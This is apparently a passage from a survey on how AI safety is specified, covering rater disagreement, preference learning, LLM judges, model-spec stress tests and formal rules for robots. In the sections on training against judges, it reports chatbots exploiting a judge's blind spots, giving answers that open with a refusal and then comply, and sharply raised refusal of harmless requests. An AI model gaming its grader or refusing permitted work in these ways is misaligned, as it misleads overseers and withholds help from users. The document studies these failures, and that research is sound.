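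For the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the reply counted as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Of the remaining ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. On 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. These figures don't show who was right. The experts write guidelines for raters, so they probably know the company's rules better than the crowd does, but a reply that breaks a rule about politics or promoting brands may not harm anyone.

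Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules inferred for each rater with those inferred from the experts' labels. Some raters called a reply unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. They had apparently rated the whole conversation by mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some also objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, because such questions can keep the conversation going. The researchers attribute both objections to the instructions, which did not make clear whether such replies were acceptable.

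In all these patterns, the raters were stricter than the experts. But the crowd's majority was far more often more lenient than the experts, so the patterns explain little of the 34%. The researchers also acknowledge that the inferred rules show what people disagree about but not why. Someone who objects to a change of subject may have misunderstood what the instructions allow, or may believe that a chatbot has a duty to correct falsehoods. Either reason would lead to the same labels, so a designer would have to talk to the raters to find out which it was.

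The researchers compared demographic groups to look for different values. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled that unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Each example is a single conversation, and the researchers do not claim that age or education caused the difference.

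### Harmful to whom?

People also consider dangers not mentioned in the instructions. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Each person saw about 50 images. They could mark an image as violent, sexual or stereotyped, and could add a comment.

Many of the 5,372 comments gave reasons outside these categories. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, many of them about images the person had marked as not harmful. Some people treated a distorted face as a technical fault, while one took it as a sign of pain. When the prompt was "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters marked the image as violent, and one pointed out that people who had not read the prompt would think the paint was blood. Others judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions were to concentrate on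 the image. Some DICES raters made a similar mistake. A third of the participants left no comments, so the comments can't show how common each reason was.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. Every demographic group gave higher ratings for harm to others:

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
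| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Participants mostly rated the harm to others higher than any group rated the harm to itself, so if "other people" means people like the participants, they generally overestimated the harm. But they may have been thinking of children or people with traumatic memories, and then they could be right. We can't tell from the label "unsafe" alone whom the rater had in mind. A fit adult might consider the corridor robot's slow pass safe for themselves but unsafe for someone with a walking stick.

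Women's ratings for themselves and for others differed less than men's did. This gap between women and men barely changed when the researchers left out sexual images and images about gender, so women were not simply reacting to pictures of women. One image, whose prompt contained a racial slur, went against the general pattern. Every Black rater labelled it safe and everyone else labelled it unsafe. Each image had about 32 raters, so probably only half a dozen were Black, but a majority vote would have overruled the people the slur targets.

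### Disagreement about serious harm

Disagreement about safety matters more because it extends beyond minor harms. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for requests designed to be of medium or fairly high harm, and less at the extremes. The study probably overstates how much people disagree in general, because the researchers sought out borderline requests. The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while traits of the raters, such as education, politics and moral outlook, explained about 2%. A designer who recruits a balanced mix of people will hear from more groups, but still can't use a person's group to predict what they will consider harmful.

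Experts can disagree badly too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. All three used the same eight-factor scoring guide. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.4 is usually the minimum acceptable value. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

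The disagreement was systematic. Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. In interviews, some described putting safety first in their work, while others emphasised keeping the person engaged or the person's culture. Suppose one psychiatrist gives 5 to a reply that immediately refers a suicidal person to a crisis line and 1 to a reply that keeps them talking, and a colleague gives the opposite scores. Both replies average 3, so a chatbot trained on the averages learns no preference between them, even though both psychiatrists had strong views.

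Jafari and colleagues claim only that such disagreement exists, which is all that three raters can show. Even if the raters had agreed, that would not have shown which replies save lives. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

### A shared core of safety

People who want different things from a robot might still agree about what it must never do. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown investigate whether a program can infer these shared limits from the preferences of users with different goals. They assume that each user has their own task reward but everyone subtracts the same penalty, K, for each unsafe action.

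Suppose people compare segments of 10 steps, and the task reward at each step is between −1 and 1. A segment can earn at most 10 for the task and at least −10, so two segments can differ by at most 20. If K is more than 20, a single unsafe action outweighs any possible advantage in the task, and every user prefers every safe segment to every unsafe one. In general, the penalty must satisfy

K > 2 × number of steps × largest task reward.

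Lin and Brown proved that a single reward function learned from unlimited comparisons then ranks all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones.

The order of the safe trajectories depends on who supplied the data. With a mixed crowd, the Bradley-Terry model ranks each trajectory by how often it wins in comparisons with all the others. Suppose the corridor robot has three safe runs (quick, medium and quiet) and one in which it knocks someone over. People who want speed supply 80% of the comparisons and rank the safe runs in that order. People who want quiet supply the other 20% and rank them in reverse. Everyone ranks the collision last. Against the three alternatives, the quick run wins 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 comparisons on average, the medium run 2.0, the quiet run 1.4 and the collision 0.

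The learned reward correctly ranks the collision last but otherwise reproduces the majority's preference for speed. If a designer later uses it to keep a robot safe on a hospital ward at night, it will also reward the robot for hurrying. Lin and Brown proved that once one group's share of the data is large enough, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. They also confirmed the bias in simulations where one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others.

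A designer can reduce the bias by giving the learned reward less weight relative to the reward for the new task, but with too little weight, the agent behaves unsafely. Lin and Brown avoid this trade-off by combining behaviours instead of rewards. Their program infers what kind of goal a user had from a set of 16 of that user's comparisons. It then learns skills that suit the different goals, such as driving to each corner of a map while avoiding hazards. A second policy, rewarded only for reaching a new place on the map, learns which skill to use at each step. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, so does any sequence of skills.

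On six simulated tasks, agents trained in this way had on average 2–3% of the safety cost of an agent trained only on the task reward. They earned 92–93% as much reward as an agent that was given the true safety penalty. Agents trained on the learned reward and the task reward, added with equal weight, had 5% of the safety cost but earned only 82% of the reward. The new method's results hardly changed when one group supplied most of the data. The method did worst on a navigation task with randomly placed hazards, where one version still had 17% of the task-only agent's safety cost.

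Lin and Brown also ran a small language test in which an agent chose between answers about pets, some of them containing harmful statements. An agent trained only on the task reward chose a harmful answer 24% of the time, while their agent never did. Their agent earned a task reward of 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the other agent, but this was about the most a safe agent could earn because the answer that fitted the task was often harmful.

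The robot experiments used segments of 16 or 64 steps and a penalty of 10, well below what the theorem requires, because larger penalties made the agents explore too little. The method therefore seems to work in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Is the core really shared?

All of the preferences in these experiments came from scripts that applied the same penalty. Lin and Brown acknowledge that nobody knows whether real people's judgements share a safety structure like this. The annotation studies suggest that they partly do. Ratings in *PluriHarms* varied less for the most harmful requests, and the two people who labelled the driving game disagreed on only 2% of the dangerous pairs that both answered. However, the DICES raters disagreed about whether changing the subject is unsafe, and the psychiatrists disagreed most where a bad reply could be fatal.

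If people disagree about which acts are unsafe, the theorem no longer protects the majority's view of safety. Suppose 60% of people consider the corridor robot's fast pass unsafe, and 40% consider it harmless and like its speed:

| Run | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Average wins out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pass | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Fast pass | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Waiting | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
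| Collision | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The learned reward ranks the fast pass above waiting, although most people consider the fast pass unsafe and waiting safe. Only the collision is certain to stay at the bottom, because everyone ranks it last.

People may also agree about what is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it. Lin and Brown point out that everyone then agrees only on ruling out runs that exceed the most permissive person's limit. If one person accepts a total cost of 5 per run and another accepts 50, the shared core allows anything up to 50. Combining skills is also less safe when costs add up. Suppose one skill has a cost of 1 at the first step and another has the same cost at the second. Each stays within a limit of 1, but an agent that switches from the first skill to the second after one step has a total cost of 2. Making the agent keep each skill for longer reduces this problem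 but leaves it less able to handle new tasks.

### Combining different judgements

A majority vote works well against independent mistakes. If each of five raters is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help if most of them misread the same instruction. When opinion is divided, the result also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 40% of people consider an answer unsafe, a panel of three will label it unsafe 35% of the time.

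Larger panels make the result more predictable, but the majority still overrules the minority. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any of these groups objects to it. This protects cautious minorities, but it would not have helped the Black raters in the image study, who were more permissive than the rest. Each added group also makes the system stricter. If ten groups each objected by mistake to 5% of harmless replies, independently and at random, the combined rules would reject about 40% of harmless replies.

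Another option is to train a separate model for each person. Li and colleagues, who collected the ratings of borderline requests, gave GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 requests and had it predict how each person would rate the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 when given that person's ratings and about 25 when given the crowd's average. Even an error of 20 points is large for a borderline request.

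Separate models make most sense when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. Someone who sees no harm in instructions for making a weapon should not set the limit for the people the weapon might be used on. The corridor robot could stay farther from people who are nervous around it, but it needs a single rule about how fast it may drive through a crowd.

Deliberation would let people hear each other's reasons before they decide. Someone who called the fast pass safe might change their mind on learning that the person in the corridor could not see the robot coming. The psychiatrists might well still disagree, since each had a considered approach. Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation for differences in values but did not test it. Deliberating over thousands of comparisons would be far too slow. It would be more practical to deliberate on recurring disputes, such as whether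 a chatbot may change the subject when a user says something false, and write the decisions into the raters' instructions.

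## Do rules in plain language settle what is safe?

After deliberating, the people who share a corridor with the robot might agree on the rule "Pass people slowly, and don't take them by surprise." Like a formula, this rule exists before the robot moves and applies to runs that nobody has judged. It also forbids the fast pass that the half-metre formula allowed. But a machine can't check the rule as written, because someone has to decide whether 0.8 m/s is slow and whether the robot surprises a person who is facing it but looking at a phone.

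### From a sentence to a reward

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes how to include plain-language rules in a constrained Markov decision process. A mapping turns a rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", into the cost function, so all interpretation happens in the mapping.

For chatbots, a second language model often reads the rule and the answer and gives a grade, which becomes the reward. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) report in *Jev-as-a-Reward* that safety training increasingly uses automated judges in place of human preference labels. An early example they cite is OpenAI's rule-based rewards from 2024, in which a language model grades answers against a set of rules that designers can combine.

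Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, and the designer has written two rules: the answer must refuse, and it must not lecture the user. The grader gives one answer a 95% probability of following the first rule but only 40% for the second. If the designer gives the rules weights of 3 and 1, the reward is 3 × 0.95 + 0.40 = 3.25. A refusal without the lecture might get 3 × 0.95 + 0.90 = 3.75, so training would favour it.

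A designer who changes a rule can have the model grade all the old answers again. With Safe RLHF, changing the 14 categories of harm would have meant asking people for new labels. But the designer still has to write the rules and choose their weights, and the model still has to recognise when an answer lectures the user.

AI companies also write much longer sets of rules for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, explain that the principles in these documents directly shape the training signals, and that language models do much of the grading. When they wrote in October 2025, OpenAI's was the only detailed public specification.

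### When good principles conflict

Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in these documents by generating requests that set two good principles against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. "Responsible creativity" and "moral instruction", for example, led to a request for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Because a neutral question is easy to sidestep, the models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. The whole process produced more than 410,000 requests.

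Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and an automated step placed each model's answer on the scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. If six answers score 3 and six score 6, the standard deviation is 1.5, which they counted as high. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

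Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. Disagreement among models trained on the same rules is more informative, because it suggests that the rules leave the question open. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and judged whether each answer complied. The majority verdict decided, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure:

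| | Random requests | Requests that divided the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| All five answers failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models gave failing answers to 9.7% of the requests that divided them most, compared with 0.7% of those that divided them least. When five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. But five models can also all answer a difficult request badly, so these failures don't prove that there is a contradiction in the rules. One of the judges, o3, was also among the models under test. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter conflicts.

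The examples are more convincing. OpenAI's specification included a principle to "assume best intentions" as well as restrictions on dangerous information. A model could not follow both when a user asked for information that could be risky but also had legitimate research uses. In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy, but the specification also included a principle that no topic is off limits and an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns.

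Some answers complied equally well with the specification but differed in how much they might protect someone. A user in a dangerous situation asked for instructions for building self-defence tools. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed them all. A bare refusal could leave the user in more danger, but the judges had no grounds in the specification for marking it down.

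Engineers can settle conflicts between formal requirements by ranking them, as Berducci and Grosu did for their cart and pole. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. They asked each model to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and put the resulting ranking at the start of its prompt. The model then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. A few models followed their own ranking more closely when the prompt included it, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models. Training on a ranking might work better than putting it in a prompt, but a fixed order may not suit many of these cases, because a small breach of privacy can be worth it to save a life even if privacy usually matters more than protection.

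### Three readers of one document

The three judges in the stress test were given the same specification and the same answers, yet they often gave different verdicts. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, with an average of 72%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The judges flagged about 40% of answers on average, and two judges who flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement:

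(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, 0.42 is "moderate".

Zhang and colleagues read through the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles rather than from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged the resulting curriculum acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy. In another case, a chatbot used a made-up example to explain how banks assess loans. o3 faulted the answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, but Claude did not flag it.

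Neither dispute has much to do with people getting hurt, so the agreement figure of 0.42 is a poor guide to how well the judges would agree about bomb recipes. But the disagreement matters for training, because a developer who used Claude 4 Sonnet as the grader would penalise about a third more answers than one who used o3 with the same document.

People also don't always read the rules the way a model does. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers checked their study's measuring tool, GPT-4o, by relabelling 152 chatbot answers it had judged. Of the 76 answers GPT-4o had flagged as unsafe, they considered about 11% safe on average, though one person disagreed with 5 of the flags and another with 15. Of the 76 it had passed, they considered fewer than 2% unsafe. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been stricter than these three people.

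### Training against a judge

Hashemzadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o's safety verdicts only to evaluate their models, and a slightly too strict judge can still do this reasonably well. Supplying the reward is harder, because training can exploit the judge's mistakes, as it did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

Lee and colleagues developed a way to test a judge for this weakness and applied it mainly to Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the answer meaningfully helps to cause harm to people, property or society. A model could earn that reward by refusing everything, so for other requests the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal.

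Developers often let a cheap judge decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a stronger model. The stronger model then never sees a harmful answer that the cheap judge is confident is safe. Lee and colleagues call such an answer a confident miss, and their test has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the question and sets a confidence threshold. On 100 test answers, a threshold of 93% was the lowest at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate.
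2. The developer then compares the judge with human labels on existing answers. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, or 11%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
3. During training, the developer tracks the confident misses, using other models as references.
4. At the end, people label a sample of the trained model's answers.

The third stage requires measuring both the number and the share of harmful answers that the judge passes. Suppose that early in training a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge confidently passes 10 of them. Later, the chatbot gives only 20 harmful answers, and the judge passes 5. The number passed has halved, even though the share has risen from 10% to 25% because the remaining harm is harder for the judge to detect.

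That is roughly what happened when the researchers trained two small chatbots, based on Llama and Qwen models, with Jev's probability as the reward. The amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 training runs, significantly in seven, but its share rose in most. In the main Llama run, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests.

The result was different when the reward was a yes-or-no grade, equal to 1 if the probability p was below one half and 0 otherwise. In both runs with this reward, which used only the Llama model, the amount of confidently passed harm rose by more than 1.5 percentage points on average. A standard test would not have revealed this. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the original Llama model gave harmful answers 29% of the time and the models trained on yes-or-no grades did so about 16% of the time, which looked like an improvement.

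The way the model learns may be one reason for the rise. It writes eight answers to each request and learns from the differences in their rewards. With yes-or-no grades, all eight answers got the same reward for 92% of the harmful requests, so the model learned nothing from those requests, and the few remaining ones had a large effect. With probabilities, the figure was 70–75%. Lee and colleagues don't establish that this caused the rise, which was significant only for medical and mental health questions, where the three psychiatrists also found it hard to agree.

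Another judge, WildGuard, had a different weakness. According to one of the two reference models, harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed became more common in both runs that used it as the reward, and in one run they doubled from about 1% to 2%. Most of the answers behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. The other reference model missed most of these answers.

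Two people checked these figures by labelling 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed but a reference model had flagged, only 13% received a final human label of "harmful". The reference models had therefore overstated the confident misses by a factor of roughly seven to nine. But the two people often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21. Ten of the confidently passed answers ended up labelled "harmful", and the two people had not independently agreed on that label for any of them.

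Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged at most one of those ten answers. Lee and colleagues see this as a blind spot that the judges share, but the answers could also have been borderline, since the people were divided about them too. The comparison with human labels in the second stage is better evidence of a shared blind spot. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, whereas with independent errors they would have missed about three. Adding more judges of the same kind may therefore catch fewer mistakes than a developer would hope.

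Training against Jev also made the chatbots less useful. On a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, the Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. When a second model compared answers to ordinary instructions, it usually picked the original chatbots' answers. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed most of this for Llama. It then won more than half of the comparisons with the original and gave harmful answers to at most 3.3% of HarmBench requests. One Qwen run still refused 70% of the harmless requests.

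None of the runs used human safety labels as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better than Jev. Human labels would certainly have cost more, since Jev's grades for a whole training run cost about two dollars. When Jev's supplier released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 answers for 14 cents and found that the two versions agreed on at least 98% of the answers in each dataset. They recommend repeating such checks after every update, because a new version of the judge can change what a rule means in practice even if its wording stays the same.

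### The same rule in English and in logic

A robot can also receive a written rule as part of its instructions. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if that rule is in English or in temporal logic. The models they tested move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. The researchers trained these models to imitate only successful, safe demonstrations of simulated household tasks. A separate program checked every test run against a formula and recorded any violation.

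In one set of tasks, the robot had to close a jar and carry it to a target. The safety rule, as written in English, required that the jar stay on the table until its hinge was closed, because lifting an open jar would spill the contents, and that it not fall or tip over. In the other set, the robot had to take an object out of a stack without toppling or dropping anything. The researchers trained three versions of each model. One received only the task, another also received the safety rule in English, and the third received the rule as a formula.

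The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched one of the objects, since a robot that does nothing breaks no rules:

| Task and model | No rule | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 39.0 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 69.7 | 58.4 | 66.7 |
| Stack, π0.5 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 61.8 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
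| Stack, SmolVLA | 77.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |

With the jar, the English rule reduced violations by 11 to 13 percentage points and the formula by 3 to 8. With the stack, neither version helped consistently, and both made π0.5 worse. Each figure comes from about 60 to 80 runs, so chance could explain many of the differences. It is less likely to explain why all three models did best with the English rule for the jar.

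Fewer violations did not mean the robots completed the task. π0.5 closed and delivered the jar without a violation in 21 of 78 runs with no rule, 19 with the English rule and 11 with the formula. The other two models did not do so in any version.

English may have worked better because these models have seen far more of it than of temporal logic. The English jar rule also included a reason, which the formula could not, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In the prompt, Peng and colleagues also wrote the formula's "until" as U, the usual symbol for the strict version that many of Greenman and colleagues' students misread. They intended the weak version, which a robot satisfies even if it never closes the jar, as long as it never lifts it.

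The training method probably limited how much any wording of the rule could help. Every demonstration was safe, so the models had no examples of a robot breaking the rule and little chance to learn which movements it forbade. The rule was also only text in the prompt, and breaking it carried no penalty. Peng and colleagues suggest using the checking program's verdicts as costs or rewards, so that the formula would directly affect training.

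That program could apply the rule only because the researchers had replaced its ordinary words with numbers. A jar counts as upright if it leans by no more than 30 degrees. In another set of tasks, a container of liquid counts as having spilled once it loses more than 15% of its contents. A robot that spilled a tenth of a cup of hot coffee on someone's hand would therefore pass, although a person reading "don't spill" would immediately object.

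## Can human judgements and formal specifications be combined?

A formula may allow a robot to spill hot coffee on someone, but it applies the same test to every run, which people can't do. Researchers have therefore tried to combine the two. One approach fixes the formula and lets people choose among the behaviours that satisfy it. Another fixes only the general form of a constraint, and people correct its numbers while they watch the robot. More recently, researchers have had a language model write the rule from warnings of danger or from a sentence describing it.

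### Preferences within a fixed formula

People sometimes prefer behaviour that breaks a safety rule. Some drivers would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than stop, and a car trained on their comparisons might do the same. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) prevent this with weighted signal temporal logic, a version of STL in which the parts of a formula carry positive weights.

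For two requirements joined by "and", ordinary STL takes the smaller of their margins, r₁ and r₂, while the weighted version uses

min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂).

Every moment covered by an "always" or an "eventually" can have its own weight too.

Suppose a robot crossing a hall has to keep its distance from people and parked vehicles. Path A exceeds the required distances by 2 m for people and 6 m for vehicles, and path B exceeds them by 5 m and 3 m. Ordinary STL scores each path by its smallest margin, which is 2 for path A and 3 for path B, so path B ranks higher. With weights of 3 for people and 1 for vehicles, path A scores min(6, 6) = 6 and path B scores min(15, 3) = 3, so path A ranks higher. Oddly, giving people the larger weight raises the ranking of the path that goes closer to them, because a larger weight makes a positive margin less likely to be the smallest.

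A third path keeps 50 m clear of the vehicles but comes 0.1 m too close to a person. Multiplying −0.1 by a positive weight gives a negative number, so this path scores below zero whatever the weights are. Karagulle and colleagues proved that the same holds for every formula. Weights can reorder the runs that satisfy a formula, but they can never rank a run that violates it above one that satisfies it with a positive margin.

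The program learns the weights by searching for values that score the preferred run higher in as many comparisons as possible. Trying 1,000 random sets of weights and keeping the best worked about as well as more elaborate methods. If someone prefers a run that breaks the rule, no weights can reproduce that preference, and the program leaves that comparison unmatched.

When a rule requires a full stop, the speed has to be exactly zero, so even a run that obeys the rule has a margin of zero, which the weights cannot change. The researchers replaced this condition with a yes-or-no signal that counts as an infinite margin when the car has stopped and as minus infinity when it has not. The remaining requirements then determine the order of the runs that obey the rule.

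Eight people compared 50 pairs of simulated drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. Every drive obeyed the traffic rule. The first two columns of the table show how often each method predicted choices it had not trained on. For the last column, the researchers simulated 100 drives that broke the stop-sign rule, paired each with one that obeyed it, and recorded how often methods trained on one participant's answers favoured the legal drive:

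| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing | Favoured the legal drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

The definition of the weights guarantees the 100%. The other methods did badly largely because their training data contained no illegal drives. When the researchers added 50 pairs with one illegal drive each, the Bradley-Terry model favoured the legal drive 87% of the time and the classifier always did. But unlike the weighted formula, neither offers any assurance about kinds of illegal driving missing from the examples. The formula also predicted people's choices at least as well as they did.

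Random search can miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of problem that software can solve with a provably best answer. Such software can't easily handle products of unknown weights, so the method takes logarithms, which turn products into sums: log(wr) = log w + log r. Logarithms need positive numbers, so the method first removes any part of the formula whose margin has the opposite sign to the whole formula's, since no choice of weights could make that part affect the result. For runs that violate the formula, the remaining margins are negative, so the method uses their absolute values.

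The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding a forbidden square. They made up preferences for five pairs of paths. Reversing one of the five preferences led the robot to take a different path.

They also used data from Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five requirements, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then predicted the order of 2025. It put 85.3% of pairs of cars in the right order in both the training races and the 2025 race, including cars that failed to start or finish. Without the requirement for lap times, it did better on the training races, at 90.2%, but got only 64.7% of the pairs right in 2025. Finishing order has nothing to do with safety, but the result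 shows how a formula with a missing variable can fit past judgements well and fail on new ones.

The same weakness matters more when the formula is a safety rule. The corridor robot's fast pass satisfies the half-metre rule and the slow pass violates it, so the fast pass ranks higher under any positive weights. If 100 people preferred the slow pass, the program could not fit any of their answers. A designer could take that as a sign the formula is wrong, but only if people had compared runs that break it. In the driving study, participants saw only runs that obeyed the formula.

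Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their method needs an expert to write the formula. They argue that learning from preferences alone is dangerous where users cannot reliably judge safety. This argument is a good reason to fix the formula for a stop sign, where the law is clear, but a weaker one for the corridor, where people can see what the formula leaves out.

### Correcting a constraint while the robot moves

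People could instead adjust the safety limit itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, developed a way to do this for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first and then plans again. The designer chooses the form of the constraint,

φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0,

where each φ is a known feature of the plan, such as a speed or a distance, and each θ is an unknown weight. A person who thinks the robot is heading for trouble gives it a direction, such as "left" or "up". How hard they push makes no difference.

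Suppose the corridor robot must stay at least a + b × speed from people, and the designer knows only that a is between 0 and 0.5 m and b is between 0 and 0.5 s. The robot starts with the middle values, 0.25 m and 0.25 s, so it estimates that it needs 0.5 m at a speed of 1 m/s. It adds a margin and plans to pass at 0.8 m, but someone presses "away".

The program draws two conclusions. It assumes that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe, so the distance they consider necessary at 1 m/s must be less than 0.8 m. It also assumes that corrections on average improve the plan, taking both the task and the true safety limit into account, and that people care more about safety as the limit gets closer. In this simple case, that means the necessary distance is at least the 0.5 m that the robot believed. Together, these give

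0.5 ≤ a + b < 0.8,

which rules out 58% of the possible pairs of a and b. The robot then takes a new guess from the middle of what remains, so that the next correction will also rule out a large share, whatever its direction. More precisely, it uses the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the remaining region, or the equivalent shape when there are more than two weights.

With r weights, each correction leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the remaining volume. This limits the number of corrections the robot can need:

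K = ln(V_target / V_start) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up,

where V_start is the volume of the original range and V_target is the volume of a ball of weights that the person would accept. If any pair of values within 0.02 of some ideal pair is good enough for the corridor, K is 8. With ten weights, each with the same range and tolerance, it is 297. Adding more features makes it more likely that the constraint can express what people mean, but it can require far more corrections.

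The method can also detect that the designer's range was wrong. If people want a distance of 0.9 m plus an allowance for speed, no allowed value of a is large enough, and the robot's guesses move towards the edge of the range. Xie and colleagues proved that if the right weights lie outside the range, the remaining region shrinks towards the range's boundary. The program therefore reports a failure if its last guess is very close to an edge. In a test with a simulated pendulum and a range that excluded the true values, it reported a failure after seven corrections.

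This check may not catch a missing variable. If people want more room when their backs are turned, and the constraint has no term for the direction they are facing, they may push the robot away in one run and bring it closer in the next. The guesses could then settle in the middle of the range, which the program would treat as success.

Fifteen people tested the method by correcting a simulated drone that had to fly through a gate and a simulated robot arm that had to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials on each task, after an average of about 16 corrections. They also corrected a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving past it, and succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of seven corrections. In the pendulum task, where the corrections were scripted, the method needed about 12 corrections, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed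 240.

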